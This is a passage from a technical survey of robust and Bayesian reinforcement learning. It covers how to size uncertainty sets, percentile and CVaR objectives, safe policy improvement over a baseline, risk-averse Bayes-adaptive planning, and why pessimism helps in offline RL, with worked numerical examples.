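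At ρ = 0.1, preparing the wrong action lowers the worst-case return by 0.08 per episode. Even a million more episodes would not improve the agent's guess, because they provide no evidence for either action. For longer episodes built on the same idea, Lu and colleagues show that regret, measured here in worst-case returns, grows in proportion to ρHK, where H is the episode length and K is the number of episodes. The agent could identify the right action from a few samples of the bad state, drawn from a generative model or from a fixed dataset that covers that state.

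Learning becomes possible again if, as Lu and colleagues assume, there is a state from which even the best policy has a worst-case return of zero. Nature does the most damage by sending the agent to that state, where the agent loses nothing by not knowing how to act. Under this assumption, their algorithm needs SAH² min{H, 1/ρ}/ε² samples, which again falls as the TV ball grows. The assumption suits a robot that earns nothing more after a fall, but not one that could get up again, because that robot needs to learn how.

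Learning can still be hard when every state is reachable in training, if some states are extremely rare. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty with a "supremal visitation ratio", which compares how often the agent may visit states after a shift with how often it visits them in training. If the ratio has no upper limit, learning can take exponentially many episodes. This affects KL and chi-squared balls too, because they allow Nature to make rare transitions common.

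When the ratio is bounded, their algorithm learns successfully with TV, KL and chi-squared balls. It plans pessimistically for changes after training by assuming the worst kernel in the estimated ball, but explores optimistically by adding a bonus to actions with few samples. Its regret scales optimally with the ratio and the number of episodes. In simulations, the learned policies got worse as the ratio rose. The exploration bonus cannot help the agent reach states that the training environment does not lead to.

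With several agents, the number of joint actions is a further obstacle, even when training can reach every relevant state. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that, in some games with long horizons, the regret of any online algorithm must grow with this number, which is more than a million for ten agents with four actions each.

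## Why robust policies are often too cautious, and how the uncertainty set is sized

The bounds in the previous section assume a given radius for the uncertainty set, but a designer working from data has to choose it. The usual method is to make the set just large enough to contain the true kernel with high probability, such as 95%. The resulting guarantee is valid but often very weak. In one inventory problem described below, a policy built this way earned nothing, while another policy earned at least about 458 in 95% of the test models.

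Much of the excess caution comes from three sources. Concentration bounds, which limit how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, are often loose. Union bounds require the estimates for all states and actions to be right simultaneously. Rectangular sets treat the estimates as independent, so the worst case can have all of them wrong at once.

### The basic guarantee

Suppose the agent builds a set 𝒫 from data, and π̂ is the policy with the highest worst-case return over 𝒫, denoted L. If 𝒫 contains the true kernel P* with probability at least 1 − δ, then the true expected return of π̂ is at least L with probability at least 1 − δ.

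The proof takes one line. Whenever P* is in 𝒫,

L = min over P in 𝒫 of R(π̂, P) ≤ R(π̂, P*)

because a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it ranges over. The agent may use the same data to choose π̂, since the inequality holds for every policy at once. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state this result for sets of any shape, rectangular or not. For a frequentist, the probability is the chance of drawing a dataset whose set contains P*. For a Bayesian, it is the posterior probability that P* is in the set, given the one dataset the agent has.

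### Guarding against too many errors

For an L1 ball around the observed frequencies, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, derive the radius

√((2/n) log(SA · 2^S / δ))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of samples of each state-action pair. With 10 states, 2 actions, 100 samples per pair and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.51. The largest possible L1 distance is 2. At this radius, Nature can move about a quarter of the probability from the best next state to the worst, at every step.

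The logarithm in this example is 12.9. The 95% confidence level contributes 3.0, the union bound over the 20 pairs another 3.0, and the factor 2^S the remaining 6.9. That factor comes from a union bound over all groups of next states, because the L1 error is twice the largest error in the probability of any such group. Union bounds add up the chances of failure as if no two failures overlapped. Even if all ten next states are equally likely, the average L1 error is only about 0.24, although a 95% guarantee for all pairs needs some margin above that. Cutting the radius to 0.1 would take about 2,600 samples of each pair.

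Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show how much of the uncertainty set's radius comes from protecting against every possible value function. If the agent knew in advance how the states rank by value, S could replace 2^S in the radius formula, and the radius would fall from 0.51 to 0.41.

Rectangularity also adds caution. Suppose a task requires ten successful steps in a row, and the agent estimates the chance of success at 0.95 for each. The estimated chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If each estimate has a lower confidence limit of 0.90, a rectangular set allows all ten to be at their limits together, which lowers the chance of finishing to 0.35. But if the errors are independent and each has a 5% chance of being that large, the probability that all ten are that large is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If the errors are also roughly normal, the true chance of finishing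 would be above 0.50 with 95% probability.

A union bound makes this worse. For all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to hold with 99.5% confidence, which lowers the limits to about 0.87 and the worst case to 0.25. The figure of 0.35 is reasonable only if the errors have a common cause, such as ice that affects every step.

### Why the set need not contain the truth

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an unnecessarily large confidence region. A single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The agent's posterior is equivalent to having seen these states 10, 10 and 1 times. An L1 ball that contains the true probabilities with 80% posterior probability has a radius of 0.277, and the worst-case return within it is 0.025.

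Most of the uncertainty in this posterior is about how probability divides between the two good states, which does not affect the return. The ball must be wide enough to cover that uncertainty, and Nature can then use the full width to make the bad state more likely. Yet the bad state's probability is below 0.077 with 80% posterior probability, so the return is at least about 0.15 with the same confidence (Lobo and colleagues give 0.17). A set containing only one kernel that gives the bad state a probability of 0.077 would produce this bound, even though the set almost certainly excludes the true kernel.

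Containing the truth is sufficient for the guarantee, but the set only needs to contain something at least as bad as the truth for the value function the agent ends up with. Let v̂ be the robust value function of the chosen policy and v its true value function. Suppose that in every state, the worst-case expectation of the next reward plus γv̂ is no higher than the true expectation. If v̂ were above v somewhere, let d be the largest gap. In the state with that gap, v̂ is at most the true Bellman update of v̂, which is at most v + γd. Then d ≤ γd, which is impossible because d is positive and γ < 1. Therefore v̂ is nowhere above v.

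Petrik and Russell use this condition to build smaller sets. Their algorithm keeps a list of value functions and, for each one, uses models drawn from the posterior to find a level that the true expected next value exceeds with high probability. It then finds the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every value function on the list, at least one distribution whose expected next value is at or below that function's level. The algorithm solves the robust MDP with these balls, adds the new value function to the list and repeats until the balls are also large enough for the latest value function. This may never happen, in which case the algorithm can fall back on ordinary credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence regions.

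One way to test for excess caution is to count how often the guarantee fails. A 95% guarantee should fail about 5% of the time, and one that never fails is too cautious. Petrik and Russell tested a single transition to five states with fixed values, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. Guarantees based on confidence regions and credible regions never failed, while those from their own method failed at the intended 5% rate. In two complete MDPs, even their method never failed, though its bounds were tighter than those of the other methods. All these methods kept the union bound over states and actions, which may explain part of the remaining caution.

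The argument depends on a Bayesian view, in which the data are fixed and only the true kernel is random. A frequentist has to account for the value function varying with the data. The guarantee also depends on how good the prior is.

### Changing the shape of the set

Behzadian and colleagues keep sets that contain the true distribution but change their shape. They prove that the robust guarantee falls short of the best one available at the same confidence by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. A set's span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected next value under its distributions, and two sets of about equal volume can have very different spans.

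The algorithm first solves the nominal model to get approximate values. It then uses a weighted norm that gives more weight to errors in the probabilities of next states with very high or very low values, so Nature can change those probabilities less. For the L1 norm, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the distance between that state's value and the median value. Finally, the algorithm resizes the set so that it again contains the true transition probabilities with the required probability.

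Experiments on five standard problems, at 95% confidence, measured how far each guarantee fell below the best nominal return. In the Bayesian version, weighting the L1 norm reduced this shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on average (geometric mean). The shortfall fell from 77% to 12% of the nominal return when balancing a pole on a cart, but only from 97% to 90% in an inventory problem. In the frequentist version, the average factor was 1.6, and the shortfall fell by 6% or less in three of the five problems. The frequentist theory also requires the designer to choose the weights from separate data, which was not done in these experiments.

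### Taking a quantile for each action

Lobo and colleagues do without explicit sets. For each action, their agent calculates the expected value in many models drawn from the posterior and takes a low quantile of the results:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of Q_α[Σ P(s, a, s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′))]

Q_α is the level that the sum exceeds with posterior probability 1 − α. This operator is a contraction, so value iteration still works. For overall confidence 1 − δ, the agent sets α to δ/S, which still relies on a union bound over states. The method also does not account for correlation between the errors in different states.

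This operator can use smaller sets because it protects one weighted sum of probabilities instead of all of them. With a lot of data and a nearly normal posterior, every credible region extends further in some direction than the sets the operator implicitly uses. At 95% confidence, it extends at least 2.5 times as far for 10 next states and 6.7 times as far for 100. The ratio grows roughly as √S, where S is the number of next states.

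Lobo and colleagues compared methods on held-out models drawn from a posterior. The table shows the expected return that each method's policy exceeded in 95% of these models. RiverSwim rewards a swimmer for reaching the far end of a river, and the goal in the population problem is to control a pest.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration bound | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |
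| L1 credible region | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Weighted L1 credible region | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Quantile for each action | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −6,933 |

The zero in the inventory column presumably means that the agent bought no stock. Replacing the concentration bound with a credible region produced most of the gain. The further advantage of quantiles over weighted regions is clear only in the population problem, because the confidence intervals overlap in the other two. The soft-robust method, which gives more weight to average returns, did better than quantiles in RiverSwim and the population problem when the required confidence was only 70%.

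### Comparing with a policy already in use

A hospital or firm often has a working policy and wants to know whether a new one is at least as good. A common test accepts the new policy only if its worst-case return is higher than the old policy's best-case return. With enough uncertainty, the old policy would fail this test when compared with itself.

Petrik and colleagues give an example in which one unknown affects both policies equally. The new policy's return is either −9 or 11, and the old one's is −10 or 10 in the same two cases. The new policy is always better by 1, but the test rejects it because −9 is below 10. They instead compare both policies under the same kernel:

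max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [R(π, P) − R(π_B, P)]

where π_B is the old policy, or baseline. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy never scores less. If the true kernel is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The drawback is that finding the worst kernel is NP-hard, even for an sa-rectangular set and a fixed π, because Nature must choose a single kernel that is bad for π and good for the baseline. The problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP if the agent knows the exact transition probabilities for the baseline's actions, because the baseline's return is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this knowledge. The assumption is plausible if the data come from running the baseline, but if the assumption is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

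The experiments tested the algorithm on a grid that modelled customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 runs, and on a battery that buys and sells energy, with results averaged over 5. On the grid, the algorithm improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did when data were scarce, while ordinary planning could do much worse than the baseline. The algorithm was also the best method in most of the battery tests, though five runs is a small sample.

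A related approach, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), keeps the baseline policy's behaviour wherever data are too scarce to justify a change. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends SPIBB to cases where the agent has to estimate the baseline.

### Minimizing regret

Without a baseline, the agent can minimize its maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the best return possible under a kernel and the agent's own return under that kernel. In the first section's example, a safe action earned 0.5 and a risky one succeeded with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case agent chose the safe action, whose regret can be as high as 0.3, compared with at most 0.1 for the risky action. Choosing the risky action three times out of four lowers the maximum regret to 0.075, but also lowers the guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0.425.

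Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding a policy with minimal worst-case regret is NP-hard, even for sa-rectangular sets. Checking that a given policy's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard, so neither problem is likely to have an efficient method. Their proof drops a restriction on policies that was necessary for an argument in the 2016 baseline paper.

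Comparing two policies is difficult partly because the worst-case transition kernel may lie in the interior of the uncertainty set. In one example, a transition probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and the gap between the two policies is largest when it equals 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. An algorithm that checks only 0 and 1 would find no gap.

They also propose preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them during use. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, and a setting c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². One setting has a maximum regret of 1/4, three settings reduce it to 1/16 and five to 1/64. These figures are for an agent that already knows which setting is best, so they exclude any losses while finding it.

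### Choosing a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing starts from a target reward τ. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* scores each action by its fragility, the smallest k for which the reward is at least τ − kd after any disturbance of size d. The agent picks the action with the lowest fragility.

That 2025 paper covers single repeated choices rather than MDPs, but the idea carries over to the safe and risky actions above. Let the nominal value of p be 0.6, and let d be the distance between the true p and 0.6. With a target of 0.5, the safe action has a fragility of zero, so the agent takes it. If the target rises to 0.55, the safe action misses it even when the nominal model is right, so the agent takes the risky action.

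The agent no longer needs a radius, but its choice now depends on the target. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model error grows, whereas an ordinary robust guarantee no longer holds once the true model is outside the set. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) adds a way to bound the probability of missing the target using past prediction errors, again for single decisions.

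### Replacing Nature with a penalty

Some robust problems are equivalent to ordinary planning in the nominal model with a penalty, or regularizer. The chi-squared ball was an example: for small radii, its worst case is the nominal mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version for s-rectangular balls. With Euclidean distances, the agent subtracts

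‖π(s)‖ (α_r + γ α_P ‖v‖)

from the nominal Bellman update in each state. Here α_r and α_P are the radii for errors in rewards and transitions, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector. If only the rewards are uncertain, the penalty depends on the policy alone and is smallest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. This helps explain why agents trained with such penalties often cope well with changed rewards. Protection against changed transitions also requires the term in v.

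The main benefit of the penalty is speed. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method. Both gave the same values. But the theory covers only small radii. With 25 states, the radius α_P must be below about 0.022 at γ = 0.9 and 0.002 at γ = 0.99.

The penalty can also add caution because these balls include "kernels" whose probabilities do not sum to one. Suppose an agent earns 1 per period in every state, and each transition leads to one of 25 equally likely states. At γ = 0.9, its return is 10 under every valid kernel. With α_P = 0.02, the penalized value is only 5.3, because Nature can in effect remove a tenth of the probability at each step.

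### Sampling error and anticipated change

All the data-based methods above size the set only for sampling error. In the L1 example, going from 100 to 10,000 samples per pair cuts the radius from 0.51 to 0.05. If the designer also expects the transition probabilities to shift by up to 0.1 in L1 distance after training, the radius with 10,000 samples has to be 0.15. Even with unlimited data it would have to be 0.1, and the designer has to estimate that shift by judgment.

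Methods that rely on a posterior need the same addition. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the kernel that produced them, so a low quantile of an action's value approaches its mean. An agent that uses only this quantile gradually loses its protection against changes in the kernel.

Designers can use knowledge of the system to decide where to allow for change. In the method of Petrik and colleagues, error limits can come from either samples or such knowledge. The physics of charging was well understood in their battery problem, so they treated only the transitions between 10 price levels as uncertain, rather than the transitions for all 1,000 state-action pairs. A designer who expected the energy market to change could enlarge the uncertainty set for prices alone and leave the battery model as it is.

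## Objectives between the average and the worst case

An agent can use a posterior over models to score policies directly, as well as to set the size of an uncertainty set. Each kernel P gives a policy π an expected return R(π, P), so the posterior gives each policy a distribution of expected returns. The agent can score a policy by the mean or the minimum of this distribution, and researchers have proposed several compromises between the two.

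### Five scores for the same policy

Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to five models. Policy A has an expected return of 10 in the first four and −10 in the fifth. Policy B returns 5 in the first four and 4 in the fifth.

The percentile criterion scores a policy by the highest return y that the policy reaches with probability at least 1 − δ over the models. As Behzadian and colleagues point out, δ = 0 gives the minimum return and δ = 0.5 gives the median. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst models, here the worst 40%.

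Smooth ambiguity aversion, which the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, applies a concave function to each model's expected return before averaging. A loss in one model then counts for more than an equal gain in another. With an exponential function, the score in units of return is

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θ R(π, P))]

where the expectation runs over the posterior. The score approaches the mean as θ falls to zero and the minimum as θ grows.

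| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 4.8 | A |
| 80% percentile | 10 | 5 | A |
| Smooth, θ = 0.01 | 5.67 | 4.80 | A |
| Smooth, θ = 0.1 | 1.77 | 4.79 | B |
| Worst-40% mean | 0 | 4.5 | B |
| Minimum | −10 | 4 | B |

The percentile criterion gives A a higher score than the mean does, even though it is meant to be cautious. Returns below the chosen percentile don't affect the score, so A would still score 10 if its return in the fifth model were minus a million. With its original return, A would score −10 at 81% confidence. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that the criterion ignores both the returns below the percentile and the mean.

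The criterion can penalize hedging. Suppose policy C returns −10 in the first model and 10 elsewhere, while policy D returns −10 in the second model and 10 elsewhere. Each has an 80% percentile of 10. An agent that flips a coin at the start to choose between them has an expected return of 0 in the first two models, so its 80% percentile is 0. The criterion therefore violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion axiom, which CVaR satisfies.

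Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik therefore recommend a soft-robust criterion, which is (1 − λ) times the mean plus λ times CVaR. If the tail is the worst 40%, B scores highest once λ exceeds 0.21. The name is confusing because other papers use "soft-robust" for a plain average over models or for a worst case with a penalty on Nature.

CVaR and the exponential score are also worst cases, taken over the models' weights. For the worst-40% mean, Nature may multiply each model's weight by up to 1/0.4, so it can raise the weights of the two worst models from 0.2 to 0.5 each. For the exponential score, as Grand-Clément notes, Nature may choose any weights but incurs a penalty of 1/θ times their KL divergence from the original ones.

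### One fixed kernel or a new one at every step

All these scores assume that one unknown kernel applies throughout. If the kernel is instead redrawn at random at every step, without the agent seeing it, only the mean kernel matters, as in the distributionally robust MDPs described earlier. Each policy then has a single expected return, so all five objectives give it the same score.

Confusing the two cases can lead to large errors. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period until it fails, and its chance of surviving each period is either 1 or 0.5, with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 10 in the first case and 1.82 in the second, or 5.91 on average. An agent that plans with the mean survival chance of 0.75 values it at only 3.08. The agent can also be too optimistic. If a fault causes a loss of 1 per period and its chance of persisting is either 1 or 0.5, with equal probability,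 the agent expects to lose 3.08, but its average loss is 5.91.

Lobo and colleagues prove that maximizing the mean return over the full posterior removes a planner's bias towards overestimated policies if the true kernel is drawn from the agent's prior. They tested this on a problem with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions. Agents that planned with the observed frequencies earned much less on average than predicted. Planning with the posterior's mean kernel reduced the shortfall slightly, and averaging returns over the whole posterior eliminated it.

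### Why exact Bayesian planning is intractable

If the kernel is fixed, an agent can learn about it while acting. The Bayes-adaptive MDP from the first section accounts for this by making the belief part of the state. For a general unknown kernel, the state becomes a pair (s, h) of the environment's state and the history so far, because the prior and the history together determine the posterior. The chance of moving from s to s′ after action a is

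E[P(s, a, s′) | h]

This is again a mean over kernels, but it changes after every transition, so the plan takes into account what the agent will learn.

This problem is hard to solve exactly because there are so many possible histories. With 10 states and two actions, each step has 20 possible combinations of action and next state, so there are about ten trillion histories of ten steps. When the only unknown is a single success rate, the agent can summarize ten trials by the number of successes and failures, which gives only 11 possible pairs. In the full MDP it has to count 200 kinds of transition, and far more combinations of counts are possible.

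A designer can restrict the prior to a short list of kernels, which gives a multi-model MDP (also called a concurrent or multiple-environment MDP). The belief is then just one weight per kernel, but as noted earlier, two kernels are enough to make the problem intractable. Considering only stationary policies, which do not learn, does not help much, because finding the best one is also NP-hard. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) reports that earlier exact methods relied on mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, and solved only small problems.

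So even the mean, which looks like the easiest of the five objectives, is hard. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that Bayesian methods can use complete information about the distribution of the unknown parameters, but that this often makes the problem more complex.

### Optimizing percentiles

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of the percentile problem have efficient solutions and others are highly intractable. An easy case is one with known transitions and normally distributed rewards. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of u(s, a) r(s, a), so it also has a normal distribution, and the score is

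mean − z × standard deviation

where z is 1.645 at 95% confidence. This is a concave function of u, which standard convex-optimization software can maximize.

In this case the percentile criterion does favor hedging. Suppose two actions have independent unknown rewards, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the same action has a mean return of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so its score is −6.4. If it splits its choices equally between the two, the mean is still 10 but the standard deviation falls to 7.1, and the score rises to −1.6.

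When transitions are uncertain, the return is no longer linear in the unknowns, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Delage and Mannor approximate the return with a second-order expansion around the mean transition kernel. The uncertainty sets in the previous section offer another approximation to the same problem.

### Soft-robust algorithms

Lobo and colleagues offer two methods for the soft-robust criterion. One draws a sample of kernels from the posterior and uses a mixed-integer program to find the best deterministic stationary policy for that sample. Binary variables, one for each state-action pair, describe the policy, and other variables represent how often the policy takes each action in each state under each kernel. With 51 states, 5 actions and 100 kernels, the program has 255 binary variables and more than 25,500 others.

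The faster method, soft-robust value iteration, replaces the average of the returns with the return under an average kernel, then lets Nature choose the weights on the sampled kernels separately in each state. This gives an s-rectangular robust MDP. Choosing the weights separately causes no loss if the kernels rank in the same order in every state, as when a weaker drug is worse at every stage of a disease. Using an average kernel causes little loss if each policy's state visit frequencies are similar under all the kernels. However, the proven error bound is loose. At γ = 0.9, it allows an error of 90% of the range of possible returns when the visit frequencies under two kernels differ by only 5% of the largest possible amount.

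In a pest-control problem, the agent used 300 transitions to learn how a pest population responds to pesticides. The policy for the mean kernel had the highest mean profit but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy based on credible regions reduced this risk, but it also lowered the mean profit and still left a long tail of bad outcomes. Both soft-robust methods achieved better combinations of mean and tail returns than the earlier robust methods.

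Gradient methods can handle larger problems because they adjust a neural network policy in small steps. Derman, Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor introduced a gradient method in 2018 that maximizes average performance over an uncertainty set. Lobo and colleagues trained some deep learning agents with this objective and others with a worst-case objective. They compared these agents with soft-robust value iteration in a simulator of tumour growth, where the agent decided each month whether to give chemotherapy. With a suitable λ, soft-robust value iteration had better mean and tail returns than either type of deep learning agent.

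Choosing λ may be difficult, though. On the 100 models used for planning, a higher λ improved the tail and lowered the mean, as intended. This pattern did not fully hold on 50 new models. The tail score averages the worst tenth of models, only five of the new ones, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### Protecting against bad luck as well

The methods described so far average over luck within each model, so they are cautious only about which model is true. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies CVaR to the total reward that the agent actually receives, so the worst outcomes also include bad luck in a good model.

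They prove that this is equivalent to a game against an adversary who can make both bad kernels and bad transitions more likely. If the agent maximizes the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, the adversary cannot make any combination of kernel and history more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.2, the limit is a factor of 5, so an adversary who doubles the probability of a bad kernel can still multiply the probability of a sequence of transitions by 2.5. The game's state includes the adversary's remaining budget for these increases.

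Their algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising actions. They tested it on a betting game and a driving task. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds with an unknown chance of winning. In the driving task, it chooses a route without knowing how long each type of road takes to drive. The table shows averages over 2,000 episodes. The mean-maximizing agent is an earlier tree-search planner.

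| Agent maximizes | Betting: mean | Worst 20% | Worst 3% | Driving: mean | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

Protecting against the worst 3% of outcomes lowers the driver's mean return by 41% and makes the gambler almost stop betting. The gambler's prior for the chance of winning has a mean of 10/11, so its first bet has about a 9% chance of losing. The worst 3% of outcomes after any first bet would therefore all be losses.

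The betting game also shows why the mean kernel can understate tail risk. The mean kernel fixes the chance of winning at 10/11, which gives three losses in a row a probability of 0.08%. Under the actual prior the probability is 3.5%, because a loss is evidence that the game is unfavourable. A planner that used the mean kernel to protect against the worst 3% of outcomes ended up with nothing in those cases.

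In the betting game with the 3% objective, tree search took about 18 seconds per episode, while approximate dynamic programming on the full Bayes-adaptive problem took 2.4 hours. Tree search still scales poorly. It computes a posterior at every chance node, so it needs a prior that is easy to update.

### Training an agent to be averse to ambiguity

An agent can also acquire a Bayes-adaptive policy without explicit planning. In meta-learning, a neural network with memory trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution. A fully trained network acts like a Bayesian agent whose prior is that distribution, even though nobody programmed it to compute beliefs.

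Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, modify this training to produce aversion to ambiguity. They first train an ensemble of agents on familiar tasks. Because the agents start from different random parameters, they tend to disagree on unfamiliar tasks, though they agree on the familiar ones. The researchers then freeze the ensemble and train another policy on both kinds of task, giving it the ensemble's action values as input. This policy becomes ambiguity-averse if acting despite disagreement leads to low rewards in this phase, and ambiguity-seeking if it leads to high rewards.

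The final policy learns how to combine the ensemble's values, so in principle it could approximate the mean, the minimum or a smooth score between them. In simple decision experiments, the trained agents became sensitive to ambiguity. However, the policy detects ambiguity only through disagreement, so it can't detect a mistake that all the members share on a new task. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that a policy with direct access to the task might learn to bypass the ensemble, which would make it useless in truly novel situations.

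An agent becomes sensitive to risk if, during training, the environment multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(βV), where V is the agent's current estimate of the outcome's value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The agent's value for an action is then approximately the mean of the outcomes' values plus β times their variance, so a negative β makes the agent risk-averse.

### How much the prior matters

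An error in the prior matters more under some objectives than others. If the fifth model's weight in the five-model example rises from 20% to 21%, policy A's mean falls from 6 to 5.8 and its worst-40% mean from 0 to −0.5, but its 80% percentile falls from 10 to −10.

The minimum depends only on which models are on the list, not on their weights. Many standard priors give positive density to every possible kernel. The minimum over all kernels would be the lowest possible return, whatever the data, so a worst-case agent has to decide which models to exclude.

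The experiments above provide little evidence about how the methods perform when the prior is wrong. Rigter and colleagues drew the true model from the agent's prior. In the pest-control problem, Lobo and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior they used for planning.

### Tail measures can reverse a plan

An agent that maximizes CVaR can also abandon its plan when it learns something new, as the worst-case agent did in the urn example. Suppose four models are equally likely and the agent maximizes its mean return over the worst half of them. Under models 1 and 2, its return is 20 whatever it does. Under models 3 and 4, a safe action yields 4, while a risky action yields 0 under model 3 and 10 under model 4. Before choosing, the agent will learn whether the true model is in the first pair or the second.

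Before the agent learns anything, the worst half consists of models 3 and 4. The risky action has an average reward of 5 across these two models, so the agent plans to take it. If the agent then learns that model 3 or 4 is true, the worst half of the remaining models is model 3 alone. The risky action has a reward of zero in model 3, so the agent now prefers the safe action.

Rigter and colleagues' agent would keep to its plan because its state includes the adversary's remaining budget. With α = ½, the adversary can double probabilities, and it uses its whole budget to ensure that the true model is 3 or 4. The agent then maximizes the ordinary mean, so it takes the risk. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, it stays consistent by considering what would have happened in other branches.

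Another solution is to apply the tail measure at every step to the value of the next state. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming* (2023) credits Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022) with using such a nested measure to keep Bayesian policies time-consistent. In the example, an agent that uses the nested measure plans to play safe from the start.

Nested measures can be extremely cautious over long horizons. For a known nominal kernel, Grand-Clément shows that nested CVaR is equivalent to an sa-rectangular robust MDP in which Nature can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. With α = ½, Nature can make a ten-step history up to 1,024 times as likely as it is under the nominal kernel.

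The nested score also depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, the agent wins a prize of 1 unless both land tails, and α is again ½. If the agent sees both coins at once, the score is 0.5. If it sees them one at a time, the score is 0, although the chance of winning is ¾ in both cases.

Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only family of measures that avoids both problems is the exponential score above, applied to the total return. Its limits are the mean and the worst case. A designer who wants a different tail measure has to accept a larger state or a score that depends on timing.

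### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that neither a pessimistic prior nor ordinary risk aversion can fully explain ambiguity aversion. No single prior fits the choices people make about Ellsberg's urns. A risk-averse agent with a prior rejects a fair gamble even when the odds are known. An agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent to that gamble but rejects one with unknown payoffs.

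This shows that ambiguity aversion is a distinct attitude, but not that an agent should have it. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe two positions. One is that an agent is irrational if it cannot settle on a prior. The other is that it is unreasonable to act confidently on a prior one has made up.

Some of the behaviour makes sense however this dispute is settled. Suppose an agent chooses between policies A and B a hundred times. If the model is drawn at random each time, always choosing A has about a 94% chance of earning more in total than always choosing B. If the same model applies to all hundred choices, there is a 20% chance that A does worse than B every time and finishes 1,400 behind. When such a loss would be ruinous, ordinary risk aversion about the total is reason enough to choose B.

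## Why pessimism works when learning from fixed data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has a statistical reason to be cautious, whether or not ambiguity aversion is rational in general. If it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and it gets no new data to correct the mistake.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records of one action, whose true average reward is 1, and a single record of each of 100 other actions, whose true average reward is 0. Each recorded reward contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good action is accurate to about 0.01. But the highest of the 100 single records is about 2.5 on average, and the chance that none of them exceeds 1 is about 3 in 100 million. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore almost certainly pick a worthless one,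 and another million records of the good action would not help.

Each estimate is unbiased, so the error comes from using the same data to estimate and to choose. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls it spurious correlation.

An agent that could keep acting would soon recover, because it would try the overrated action, get little reward and lower its estimate. Many online algorithms therefore use optimism. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the action with the highest plausible value, so the agent either does well or learns that it was wrong. Offline, the agent cannot learn from its mistake, so the natural choice is the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, which picks the action with the highest value after subtracting a margin for error. In the example, a standard 95% margin is 3.9 divided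 by the square root of the number of records. This margin lowers the good action's estimate by 0.04 and the others by 3.9, and the agent picks the good action with probability above 99.99%.

### Where the loss comes from

Let R(π) be a policy's true expected return and R̂(π) the agent's estimate of it. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one with the highest estimate, the agent's loss is

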